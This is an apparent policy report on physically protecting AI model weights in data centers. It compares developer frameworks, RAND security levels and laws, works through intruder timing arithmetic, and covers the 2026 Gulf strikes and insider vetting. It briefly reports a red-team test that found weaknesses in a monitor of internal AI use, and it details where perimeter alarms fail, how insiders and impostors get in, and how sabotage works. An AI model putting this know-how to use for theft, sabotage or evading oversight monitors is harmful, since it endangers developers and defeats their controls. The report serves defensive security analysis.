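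In the same update, Anthropic added goals for data center physical security and platform security. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centers and runs more machines directly, without a cloud provider's software layer. The goals are part of a broader list of security improvements, and the company aims to achieve "a strong majority" of that list by July 1, 2027, so it could meet its target and still miss some of the physical security goals. Even so, this is a more direct commitment to protecting data centers than the 2025 office controls, and Anthropic can't leave physical security to a landlord at data centers it owns.

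### What the other developers promise

Most other developers' frameworks cover security more briefly. They also change often, so the table gives the edition for each.

| Developer and text | Attackers covered | Physical content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Most non-state groups, basic insiders and untargeted state attacks | Office security and destruction of media; equivalent controls at cloud partners |
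| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Those matching RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | RAND's measures, by reference |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Left to the company's own threat model | General security controls, with independent audits |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | For high-risk models, most cybercrime groups and insider threats | For critical-risk models, tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth as likely future requirements |
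| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Unauthorized access in general | The general security of Amazon's cloud |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hacking and theft in general | No specific measures |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Motivated non-state actors | No specific measures |

Google DeepMind makes the most direct use of RAND's work. It recommends security aligned with SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that could substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Because RAND's levels include physical measures, these recommendations cover data center security even though DeepMind's framework lists no specific physical measures. At SL2, this changes little at a large cloud site. DeepMind presents the levels as the minimum for the whole field, similar to Anthropic's position on SL4.

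OpenAI discussed data centers in more detail in a 2024 post on secure infrastructure for advanced AI than in its framework. It expected conventional controls to include round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules and bans on bringing in or removing data storage devices. It also proposed research into ways to isolate a site remotely or wipe its data after a suspected intrusion. OpenAI was calling for industry-wide investment, so the list is evidence of what it considers necessary, but not of what its landlords do.

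xAI's standard is the easiest to interpret. If a foreign intelligence service stole its weights, the company would not have broken its promise, because the promise covers only non-state attackers. Meta's text is harder to test. It limits protection for its most dangerous category of model to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable, and the company decides what that means.

Each developer judges whether it has met its own standard. Outside auditors can inform that judgment, but no framework in the table authorizes an outside body to approve a building.

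### When the developer is also the landlord

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can protect their own models in buildings they own without a contract, because each company employs the researchers, the guards and the technicians. RAND's SL3 rule against relying on a landlord's guards therefore affects them only in leased halls.

A hyperscaler's safety framework covers the models it develops, so a developer that rents data center capacity from it, such as Anthropic, depends on its contract, the cloud provider's security documentation and the audit reports. The provider may also be a direct competitor with physical access to the developer's model weights. Stealing them would be commercially reckless because the cloud business depends on customers' trust, and Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. These incentives would not deter a rogue employee or a recruited spy.

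Anthropic already offers stricter hosting to some customers. Its versions of Claude for national security work are available in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from an accredited network.

### What the law adds

Of the main AI laws, only the EU's AI Act directly requires developers to protect a model's physical infrastructure. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and that infrastructure. The act doesn't define "adequate" in terms of specific attackers or measures.

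Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. The code calls for limiting access to data centers to people who need it and for regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices. A company may use other measures that achieve the same objective. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, is a sample for developers to adapt and is based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

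Anthropic has signed the code, but the code's coverage of insiders is hard to reconcile with ASL-3. Anthropic says separate documents address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so the policy may not describe all of the company's obligations to European regulators.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased model weights. It sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't specifically require developers to address building security. But developers must follow what they publish, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a new reason to keep their commitments vague, since "appropriate physical security" is much harder to violate than "hourly patrols at every site."

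New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to describe "administrative, technical, and physical" protections, including against sophisticated actors, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. In both states, a developer could meet the publication requirement while openly stating that its protections don't cover nation-state attackers.

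### Why developers say little

Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defenses. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. This keeps the details from most criminals, but a state could get them by recruiting one employee, so the redactions help most against the attackers ASL-3 already covers.

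Developers also want room to change their methods. Anthropic found the lists of required controls in its earlier policy "overly rigid" and now relies more on arguing that its protections are sufficient. The case for flexibility is stronger for software defenses, which may be obsolete within a year, than for walls and guard posts, which change slowly and which governments have specified in advance for decades.

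Critics doubt that outsiders can hold a company to such an argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. He is equally skeptical of "public goals" that the company doesn't treat as commitments. The objection is stronger for data centers, because users can probe a model's safeguards from home, but almost nobody can test a server hall without the owner's permission.

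Confidential outside testing could answer part of this question without helping attackers, and Anthropic already allows it in another area. In early 2026, according to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and it disclosed publicly that the test had found weaknesses but withheld certain details. A team that tried to break into a data center could report on the same terms if the landlord permitted the test.

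## Perimeters, guards and the time needed to stop an intruder

Cloud companies publish lists of the security equipment at their data center perimeters, but these lists can't show whether guards would arrive before an attacker reached the servers. That depends on where the first alarm goes off, how long the remaining barriers hold and how far away the guards are.

### What the cloud companies describe

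Google's June 2024 overview mentions cameras, vehicle barriers and lasers. An older post on the company's blog, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), describes six layers of physical security and explains how the outer ones work. Every gate or door has to close before the next vehicle or person can badge in, and the system alerts security staff if a door stays open too long. Trucks need approval to reach the loading dock, which is physically isolated from the rest of the building. A guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves.

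The rules for the dock make sense because a truck could bring people and heavy tools through such a large opening. But Wong works for Google and described a visit in June 2020, so her account is better evidence of how Google meant its system to work then than of conditions at every site now.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, uses guards, fences, video surveillance and alarms, according to the March 2026 AP news report *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud describes perimeter fences, bollards, cameras and guard patrols.

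Industry guidance is similarly general. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, a reference guide from a US trade body, calls for overlapping layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't let an intruder through. It also recommends involving security staff before the owner buys land or signs a lease, because a poor location can make adequate protection very expensive. The guide bases spending on each owner's risk assessment, so an owner planning for copper thieves and one planning for a foreign commando team could both follow the principles. The association plans to publish more detailed best practices.

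### Detection, delay and response

Nuclear security engineers use a test that can distinguish between two sites with the same equipment. An alarm starts a clock. The barriers still ahead of the intruder determine how much time is left, and the guards have to arrive before it runs out:

delay remaining after first detection > response time

Barriers that intruders pass before anyone detects them give guards no extra time to respond. If nobody notices someone cutting through a fence, it doesn't matter whether the cutting takes ten seconds or an hour.

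The table below applies the test to an imaginary site, using illustrative delays. An intruder climbs the fence, crosses open ground, forces a door, crosses the server hall and breaks into a locked rack. Guards need 300 seconds to respond.

| Obstacle | Delay | Time left if detection comes as the intruder reaches it | Result with a 300-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 s | 310 s | Guards arrive with 10 s to spare |
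| Open ground | 30 s | 300 s | No margin |
| Door | 60 s | 270 s | Guards arrive 30 s late |
| Hall | 30 s | 210 s | Guards arrive 90 s late |
| Rack | 180 s | 180 s | Guards arrive 120 s late |

Although the fence is the weakest barrier in the table, only a sensor there would alert the guards early enough to stop an attack. Even an excellent alarm on the door would alert them too late.

Even the fence sensor leaves a margin of only ten seconds. Animals and wind also set off fence alarms, so an operator will usually check a camera before sending anyone. If the 300 seconds cover only the guards' journey and the operator takes 20 seconds to check, the guards arrive ten seconds late. On a large campus, driving can take most of the response time. A guard needs 180 seconds to drive two kilometers at 40 km/h, plus time to get out of the vehicle and put on any equipment.

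The test also shows where a stronger barrier helps most. If the owner adds 60 seconds of delay at the rack, the time left after a door alarm rises from 270 to 330 seconds, which is enough. Adding the 60 seconds at the fence instead would not help against an attack first detected at the door. Delay close to the target is useful wherever the alarm comes from, but sensors are most useful far from the target.

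Sensors sometimes miss people, so engineers also estimate the probability of detecting an intruder in time. In the example, only the fence sensor gives the guards enough time to stop the intruder. If it detects 80 percent of intruders, the guards can interrupt at most 80 percent of attacks, however good the indoor alarms are. A door alarm would also come early enough if the guards could respond in 240 seconds. If that alarm works 90 percent of the time, independently of the fence sensor, the chance of detecting the intruder in time rises to 98 percent (1 − 0.2 × 0.1).

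Once the guards arrive, they still have to stop the intruders. Their arrival may be enough to stop a burglar. But if they have an even chance of defeating an armed team, the site stops about 49 percent of such attacks, even though it detects 98 percent of them.

A list of equipment reveals little by this measure. Google's overview mentions lasers but doesn't give their location, so an outsider can't calculate how much warning they provide. In the example, a beam at the perimeter could give 310 seconds of warning, while one inside the hall would give 210 seconds or less.

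### Five minutes or fifteen

Thiergart and colleagues adopt two alarm response times from the US rules for SCIFs. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in open storage, meaning it is accessible outside locked containers. They must respond within 15 minutes if it is in closed storage, meaning staff lock it in government-approved containers whenever they leave the room.

These categories suit paper files better than servers. A server running a model holds the weights in memory day and night, and staff can't lock it in a safe when they go home. The draft requires shielded enclosures for racks in the Weight Enclave, but these are meant to block leaking signals and aren't necessarily hard to force open. A working server hall therefore most naturally counts as open storage, which needs the 5-minute response, although the facilities chapter doesn't settle this explicitly.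 The answer matters because with a 15-minute response, the imaginary site would fail even with a perfect fence sensor. The intruder would need only 310 seconds, and the guards would take 900.

The chapter also doesn't set a minimum time for which walls, doors or racks must resist attack, so an operator could meet the 5-minute response rule at a building that an attacker can get through in three minutes. The draft requires sensors at every entry point to a Red Zone and motion detection inside it, but at the imaginary site these would first detect the intruder at the door, 30 seconds too late.

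Thiergart and colleagues partly address this with a principle called security in depth, which uses outer layers such as fences and controlled areas to detect intruders before they reach the Red Zone. They want the principle to influence the choice of site and the building layout. Earlier detection could provide the missing 30 seconds, but the chapter says the layers "may include" fencing and gives no minimum warning time.

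The chapter doesn't specify how many guards must respond or what weapons they need. RAND asks for several armed guards at SL5 but gives no response time. The two documents partly fill each other's gaps, so a developer that wants SL5 protection would do well to combine them and add a minimum delay for intruders.

### Why sabotage shortens the clock

A thief also has to get out, which gives the guards extra time. Retracing the route across the hall, open ground and fence adds 70 seconds at the imaginary site if the door is still open. The thief therefore escapes 340 seconds after an alarm at the door. Guards who arrive 300 seconds after that alarm would be too late to protect the rack but could still catch the thief leaving with the drive.

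A saboteur doesn't need to leave, and may not need to reach the rack either. If the target is a transformer in the open ground, the saboteur reaches it 40 seconds after touching the fence. No plausible guard force responds that fast across a large campus. Someone who shoots at the transformer from outside the fence, or flies a drone into it, leaves guards no time to respond. Against these attacks, the site has to rely on spare parts and barriers around the equipment, instead of the guards it relies on to stop thieves.

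Someone who plants a hidden device also finishes the job at the rack, but has to remain undetected. If an alarm goes off, the operator knows somebody was inside and can search the hall, replace keys and take suspect machines out of service. For this kind of intrusion, reliable detection matters more than a fast response.

Unlike a museum or a nuclear plant, a data center could also respond to a confirmed alarm by cutting network connections and erasing the keys that decrypt the weights. If that took ten seconds, even an alarm at the rack would come early enough to protect the weights. OpenAI's 2024 post on secure infrastructure proposed research into measures of this kind. But an attacker who only wants to interrupt work could set off the alarm on purpose, so a site with automatic erasure would need another copy of the weights elsewhere and a way to restart safely.

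The timing test is of little use for assessing the threat from someone the guards let in, such as an employee or a fake repair technician with a convincing work order, because no alarm goes off.

### A defined attacker

The delays in the table depend on the intruder's tools. A door that resists a crowbar for a minute may resist an explosive charge for only a few seconds. To measure delay, designers have to decide what kind of attacker they expect, how many people will come and what they will bring. A design basis threat makes these assumptions a requirement by describing in writing the attackers that a site's defenses must be able to defeat.

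The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat for commercial nuclear plants. The public version describes trained and dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or die and may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. They can attack in several groups from different directions. The NRC keeps further details secret.

Plants must have at least ten armed responders available at all times. At least every three years, the NRC also tests each plant in a force-on-force exercise, in which a trained team carries out a mock attack with simulated weapons. The exercise tests detection, delay and response together, including whether the guards win. It can reveal a badly placed guard post or a door that takes less time to breach than the designers assumed, though it isn't perfectly realistic because the plant gets advance notice and nobody can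 use real explosives. These rules are long-standing, but a 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its security requirements.

Neither Google's overview nor Wong's account describes the physical attackers that a site must withstand, gives a guard response time, or reports the result of a mock attack. Google may well have all three elements of this system internally and have good reason not to publish the details.

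The nuclear system shows that some security information can be made public. A cloud company could publish its design basis threat in general terms, such as a small armed team with power tools and inside help, and have an outside body report how many sites passed a test. Developers renting data halls could then see whether the company prepares for attackers more dangerous than burglars, without the disclosure giving attackers much useful information.

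RAND's operational capacity classes aren't specific enough to serve as a design basis threat for a building. An OC4 operation has 100 people and $10 million, but an engineer can't tell from those figures whether three or thirty attackers would come over the fence, or whether they would bring a saw or a bomb. Someone has to work out what physical attack those resources could support before a designer can choose a wall.

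Copying the nuclear system in full would be harder to justify. The worst outcome at a power plant is a radiation release that harms people nearby, and the equipment that prevents it sits in fairly few heavily built rooms. At a large AI campus, valuable machines can fill several long buildings, with cooling and power equipment outside. A force of ten might be plenty at one of these sites and far too small at another. The nuclear system's order of work is still worth borrowing. The owner defines the attacker, designs the site around that attacker, and then tests the site.

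### Armed break-ins

RAND distinguishes an armed break-in from ordinary unauthorized entry by the intruders' better training and wider range of methods, which can include drugging the guards or using violence. The operation can still be covert. It costs much more than sneaking in, and capture is a bigger risk for the organization behind it, because trained agents are easier to trace to their sponsor than a burglar hired anonymously. According to RAND, a confrontation can also escalate quickly because the intruders want to avoid arrest.

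RAND's example of an armed break-in is far less sophisticated. In 2007, robbers broke into a colocation site in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in at the site in two years. According to press reports from the time, intruders cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw.

If those reports are right, the strength of the doors did not matter. An attacker chooses the quickest route, so the timing test has to cover walls, roofs and loading docks as well as the official entrance. A lone guard is also a weak defense, because the alarm and the response may both depend on one person whom the robbers attack first. A second guard in a separate room, or a monitoring center elsewhere that reacts when the guard stops checking in, would remove that dependence.

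The repeated break-ins are at least as worrying as the violence. After three burglaries, the operator knew that the site's defenses didn't work against local criminals, yet robbers got in a fourth time. But the case is weak evidence about a modern AI campus, because it happened almost two decades ago at a small commercial site and the robbers took equipment of modest value. It shows that criminals will use force to get into a data center, but it doesn't show that a state would do so for model weights.

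RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers a 60 to 80 percent chance of success against a company with basic defenses. Armed guards, early detection and strong racks should lower that chance.

### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

The clearest case of a military attack on a hyperscaler's buildings came in March 2026, after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on February 28. On March 1, AWS reported that objects had struck one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). Late the next day, the company confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. AP attributes the strikes to Iran.

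In a statement quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, further damage from water used to put out fires. At the time, it expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections.

Recovery went much worse than that. In mid-September, AWS said it could not restart several of the damaged sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customer data in both countries is permanently lost.

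The guards and fences were there to stop people on the ground, so they didn't fail in the usual sense. AWS's main protection against losing a building is redundancy. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, each a group of data centers. The zones are physically separate but no more than 100 kilometers apart. If one data center fails, others in the same zone normally take over its work. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing several data centers in one zone could leave too little capacity to take over the work.

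Goel reports that the drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE. Separating zones by up to 100 kilometers is a sensible precaution against a fire or a local power failure, but one military campaign can reach every zone in a region. AWS therefore advised customers to restore their data from backups in other regions and consider moving their work there.

The strikes hit ordinary cloud services such as storage, databases and virtual servers, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone was after model weights. If a similar strike hit a frontier training campus, its owner could lose months of work even if a copy of the weights survived elsewhere, because there may be no equivalent building ready to take over. RAND's advice to keep few copies reduces the risk of theft, but the Gulf strikes are a reason to keep at least one copy far away, at an equally well-protected site.

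Damage can also make theft easier. After a strike, firefighters and repair crews need to enter quickly, walls may have holes and cameras may have no power. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service because they expect staff to bypass security while rushing to restore it. Its SL5 list forbids such bypasses even when the system is down. In a burning building, rescuing people has to come before checking badges, so an operator needs a plan for securing the racks and erasing keys before the fire crew arrives.

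### Where the state's duty begins

US rules explicitly exempt nuclear plant operators from defending against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC has also left defense against aircraft to the military and other federal agencies, but it requires plants to prepare for the fires and explosions that a crash could cause.

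No comparable US rule divides responsibility for AI data centers, but a similar division would make sense. Private US companies generally may not jam or shoot down drones, even over their own land, but they can detect them, strengthen roofs, put screens around transformers, space buildings farther apart and keep spare parts. After the Gulf strikes, the UAE began to consider underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Earth and concrete would protect servers much better than an ordinary roof, but cooling and power equipment would still need connections to the surface.

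No private guard force could stop a ground attack by soldiers either. RAND thinks a military takeover would not be very difficult for a state but would have enormous downsides and probably provoke serious retaliation. The main protection is therefore deterrence, which no company can provide. Deterrence works best in peacetime, when an openly military attack would be an act of war, and is much weaker once a war has started, as it had in the Gulf.

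The hardest cases fall between a robbery and an invasion, such as an attack by a small, well-trained team that might work for a foreign state, though nobody could prove it that night. The company's guards would meet the team first, whoever was responsible in principle for stopping it. They can realistically only raise the alarm and delay the attackers until police or soldiers arrive. If armed police need ten minutes to reach the imaginary site, the barriers provide at most 310 of those 600 seconds of delay, and the guards have to provide the other 290. An agreement with the local police on response times, tested in joint exercises, may therefore help more than a few extra guards.

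Government help may also need to start long before an attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that the strongest protections for AI research secrets may be impossible without government assistance. The same may be true of perimeters, because intelligence agencies are best placed to know whether a foreign state is preparing to attack a site. A developer that learns of the threat only after construction may already have placed its transformers next to a public road.

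The choice of country also determines whose forces will defend the site and whose might attack it. AWS, an American company, depended on air defenses it didn't control to protect its buildings in the UAE and Bahrain. RAND recounts that during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the country's own military sent armed soldiers into data centers nationwide and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Calling the authorities would have been useless, and armed guards would mainly have put more lives at risk.

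## Who may enter the halls, and how they are checked and watched

Technicians, cleaners and contractors have permission to pass the fences and alarms meant to stop intruders, and some of them work within reach of the servers every day. Data centers protect themselves from these insiders by limiting who gets in and for how long, searching them, and watching what they do. The cloud companies publish more detail about these controls than about their guard forces, so there is better evidence for comparing the controls with RAND's lists and the SL5 Standard.

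### A technician's path at a commercial data center

According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an employee who needs to enter a data center must request access, give a business reason, name the layers of the building involved and accept a time limit. Outside contractors need an AWS employee to apply for them. A manager responsible for the area helps review requests. Microsoft uses a ticketing system and renews access only while the business need lasts. Google has six security layers, and Wong writes that someone whose permission covers only the second can't go on to the third.

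At Microsoft, a technician passes a two-factor check with biometrics after entering the building and another before any highly sensitive area. *Nitro System security in context*, part of AWS's description of its server design, states that staff must pass a two-factor check at least twice to reach the data center floor. At some layers of a Google site, people swipe a badge and step into a circle lock, a tubular doorway that scans their eyes and admits one person at a time, so nobody can follow them through. AWS describes an alarm that sounds when someone enters without authenticating, but the alarm doesn't physically stop them.

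Microsoft then screens technicians with full-body metal detectors when they enter and leave the data center floor. It allows only approved devices on the floor and films the front and back of every rack. The exit screening matters most for preventing theft, because it can detect the metal in a stolen drive. But a belt or loose screws will also set off the detector, so finding the drive depends on how carefully the guard searches.

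Microsoft lists locked server racks among its controls, so the technician may need a key. Staff match each key to the person's badge, audit the keys daily and never let them leave the site. If someone loses a key, Microsoft may change the lock on a single rack or, in the worst case, rekey the entire building.

AWS does not let storage media leave its data centers until staff have destroyed or sanitized it. Microsoft requires two operations employees to supervise any media that leaves the secured area.

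Visitors face more checks. Microsoft requires them to get approval in advance, sign a confidentiality agreement and show identification, and it escorts them throughout the visit. Their badges open no doors and expire within 24 hours if not returned. AWS also escorts visitors. Neither company describes an escort rule for its own authorized technicians, who can presumably work alone.

Microsoft and AWS both log entries. Microsoft reviews quarterly who still needs access, and AWS automatically cancels employees' access when its personnel system records that they have left. Microsoft normally keeps video for at least 90 days. If a search found a device four months after someone hid it, the log might still show who had been in the room, but the video could be gone.

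| Step | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that expires | Yes | Yes | Permission by layer; expiry not described |
| Badge or other factor plus biometrics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against following | Alarm if a door stays open | Alarm for entry without authentication | One-person circle lock |
| Metal detection | On entering and leaving the floor | Not described | Yes, but place not described |
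| Escort for visitors | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Log of entries | Yes | Yes | Badge check at every access point; log not described |

"Not described" means only that these documents don't mention the step, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies. Outside auditors may test AWS's electronic locks and review its camera footage, which is better evidence that the controls work than a published description.

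### The same technician in a Red Zone

The SL5 Standard requires a mantrap at every entry and exit of a Red Zone, with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person. Google's circle lock serves much the same purpose. The standard differs more from existing practice in what it requires once someone is inside.

Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, only people with SenL-5, the top sensitivity level, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors and employees at SenL-4, needs continuous escort by a SenL-5 holder, who must log everything the escorted person does. The draft's two-person rule also applies. On a strict reading, an outside technician doesn't count as one of the two, so replacing a power supply takes three people. A technician with SenL-5 would need only one cleared colleague.

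The draft bans wireless devices, so the technician would have to leave their phone and smartwatch outside and connect a diagnostic laptop by cable.

RAND's lists add searches for anything the technician leaves behind, with device sweeps at SL3 and inspections of every device at SL5. At RAND's example intervals, a planted device that searchers can recognize works for at most a month at SL3 and a week at SL5 before they find it. RAND is also stricter about vendors, because its ban on third parties would exclude the draft's escorted vendor wherever the Red Zone and the protected setup are the same room.

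RAND's rule removes a group of potential spies, but the operator then needs its own specialists for every kind of equipment. The draft avoids this by letting the vendor's specialist in, but it relies on the escort to notice anything wrong. An escort can easily stop someone from pocketing a drive, but is unlikely to know whether a new power supply contains a transmitter, so the escort needs technical training as well as the right clearance.

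The two-person rule, called two-person integrity, forces an attacker to recruit two people who must then end up in the same room. The NIST catalog behind the draft suggests rotating such duties to make collusion harder, but rotation offers limited protection against a patient attacker. Suppose 200 technicians work the same shift, two of them secretly work for the same state, and the operator draws new pairs at random every day. The two have a 1 in 199 chance of being paired on a given day, and about a 69 percent chance of being paired at least once over 230 working days. The operator can reduce this risk by pairing technicians with people from a separate team, so that the attacker has to recruit from both teams.

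The draft's rule that only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted causes a problem outside the server hall. Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights, but a Red Zone also includes any office with access to the protected network. A developer with 300 researchers in such an office would have to designate all of them as custodians or have actual custodians escort them all day. The first option would make the level meaningless, and the second isn't practical. A separate clearance for entering a Red Zone, without any rights over the weights, would solve this.

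### Which levels the documented controls match

| Measure | Source | Closest documented practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized entry; restricted and logged visits | RAND SL2 | Microsoft and AWS describe both |
| Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route | RAND SL3 | Several barriers on the normal route |
| Frequent sweeps for intruders | RAND SL3 | Patrols and inspections at Microsoft, with no interval given |
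| Routine sweeps for unauthorized devices | RAND SL3 | None described |
| Paper and electronic record of every entry | RAND SL4 | Electronic records |
| No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the setup | RAND SL4 | Microsoft restricts devices but tolerates visitors' phones |
| No third parties in the setup | RAND SL4 | Microsoft and AWS admit approved outsiders |
| Supervised access for everyone | RAND SL5 | Escorts for visitors; cameras on every rack at Microsoft |
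| Frequent inspection of every device | RAND SL5 | Automatic tamper detection at Google |
| Two authorized people always present | SL5 Standard | Two employees for media transport at Microsoft |
| Unescorted entry only at the highest sensitivity level | SL5 Standard | Access by business need |

The documented controls cover SL2 well and much of SL3. The clearest gap at SL3 is the search for hidden devices. Microsoft's guards patrol its buildings, but they look for people and open doors, and would miss a device the size of a cable connector.

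Phones are the clearest mismatch between SL4 and documented practice. Microsoft lets visitors carry personal phones and laptops in its server rooms, but they may use them only for emergency calls and notes, and may not take photos or plug a phone into anything. A visitor can stand next to a rack with a camera and a radio transmitter, and only a rule and an escort prevent misuse. The exception for emergency calls is sensible, but fixed telephones in the hall would make it unnecessary.

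Google uses tamper detection as a partial substitute for supervising everyone. In May 2024, it described defenses against attackers who already have legitimate access to the data center floor. In certain scenarios, Google puts racks in secure enclosures that can alert guards to tampering. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that someone has opened a machine, Google's systems can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work elsewhere. Sensors may be better for constant monitoring than a colleague, who can get tired or bored or take a bribe.

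Google concludes that even an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data". This is too strong as a general claim, because it depends on the sensors detecting the attack and the systems classifying it as hostile. Genuine repairs also involve opening the rack and the machine, so the systems need a way to exempt approved work. A technician with a real work order and a hidden purpose could exploit that exemption.

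### People with permission to be there

The best-known case of this kind is the Stuxnet operation, in which malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that a mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the plant's control systems or an engineer's device. According to the report, the operation set up multiple front companies just to get the mechanic into the plant, and attacked five vendors as a preliminary step.

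This press account remains an allegation, but the effort it describes is within the means of RAND's OC5 attackers. Most of the checks at a commercial data center would do little against it. The mechanic worked for a company and had a reason to be there, so a request form would have recorded a legitimate business need, and a biometric reader would have confirmed that he was the approved person. A ban on USB devices, enforced by a search, would have been more likely to stop him, as would a second person who knew that the job didn't require a USB device.

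Impostors need less preparation. The thieves at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank posed as night cleaners, and RAND describes intruders who talk their way back into a room by claiming to have left something inside. RAND adds that any service that gives someone access to the room can serve this purpose, even if it has nothing to do with the computers. Cloud companies address this by granting access layer by layer, so that a generator technician never reaches the servers. This separation is harder to maintain in AI halls with liquid cooling, because the pipes run to the racks and the people who fix leaks have to work there.

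Neither case took place in a hyperscaler's server hall, where checks are much stricter than at a bank office at night. RAND reports that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 data breaches made public by US government bodies involved some physical element. That figure helps little, because its source may define "physical" differently from RAND and might count a lost laptop, for instance. Public cases show that states and criminals use this method, but not how often it would work against a modern data center.

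### What private checks can find

A US employer can lawfully check court records, past jobs and degrees, interview references, and, with the applicant's consent, look at credit history. These checks are a good way to find a fraud conviction or an invented degree, but they are unlikely to expose a foreign agent with a clean record, because the relevant evidence, if anyone has it, is mostly in intelligence files that private companies can't search.

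Thiergart and colleagues try to get as much as possible out of private sources. Applicants at every sensitivity level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The requirements grow with the level:

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
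| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; acknowledgment of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

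Monitoring is important because a spy can recruit an employee long after the company hired them. The NIST catalog notes that open disgruntlement and conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime. A manager may notice these signs without special technology, but a trained agent would take care not to show them.

State law limits both vetting and monitoring. Under California's law on investigative consumer reports, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* discusses, an employer that gets such a report from an outside investigator must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, obtain written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't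 see a counterintelligence assessment. His concern is reasonable, since a planted applicant could learn what had aroused suspicion, but the right to a copy also lets an innocent applicant correct a mistake.

California's rules probably affect researchers at the head office more than technicians, because many large data centers are in other states. But those states have their own laws, and the SL5 draft names Illinois, whose biometric data law requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or eye scans.

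### What a government clearance adds

The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a US government summary, describes national security vetting as a decision about whether to trust someone in a position that could materially affect national security. Government investigators can search law enforcement and intelligence records. Some agencies also require polygraph tests, which federal law mostly forbids private employers to use. An applicant who knowingly lies on the official form commits a federal crime. Vetting continues after hiring, according to a RAND guide for applicants to government jobs.

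A company can't simply obtain security clearances for its technicians, because individuals can't apply alone and usually need a government agency or a contractor with classified work to sponsor them. This is why Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts as one possible route, along with information sharing and new legal authority. Non-US citizens generally can't get a clearance. According to Just Security, about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, so requiring a clearance for everyone with a desk in the Red Zone could exclude much of the workforce. The requirement would be less disruptive for repair crews. AWS already limits physical access to its GovCloud data centers, which serve US government customers, to US citizens, although citizenship is weak evidence of whether someone is trustworthy.

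Clearances also fail. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency. Clearance records can also help an adversary recruit insiders, because they list debts, relatives and foreign contacts. RAND recounts that a China-based group used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management and compromise tens of millions of these records. A developer that collects similar records from all its staff creates a smaller target of the same kind and needs to guard it accordingly.

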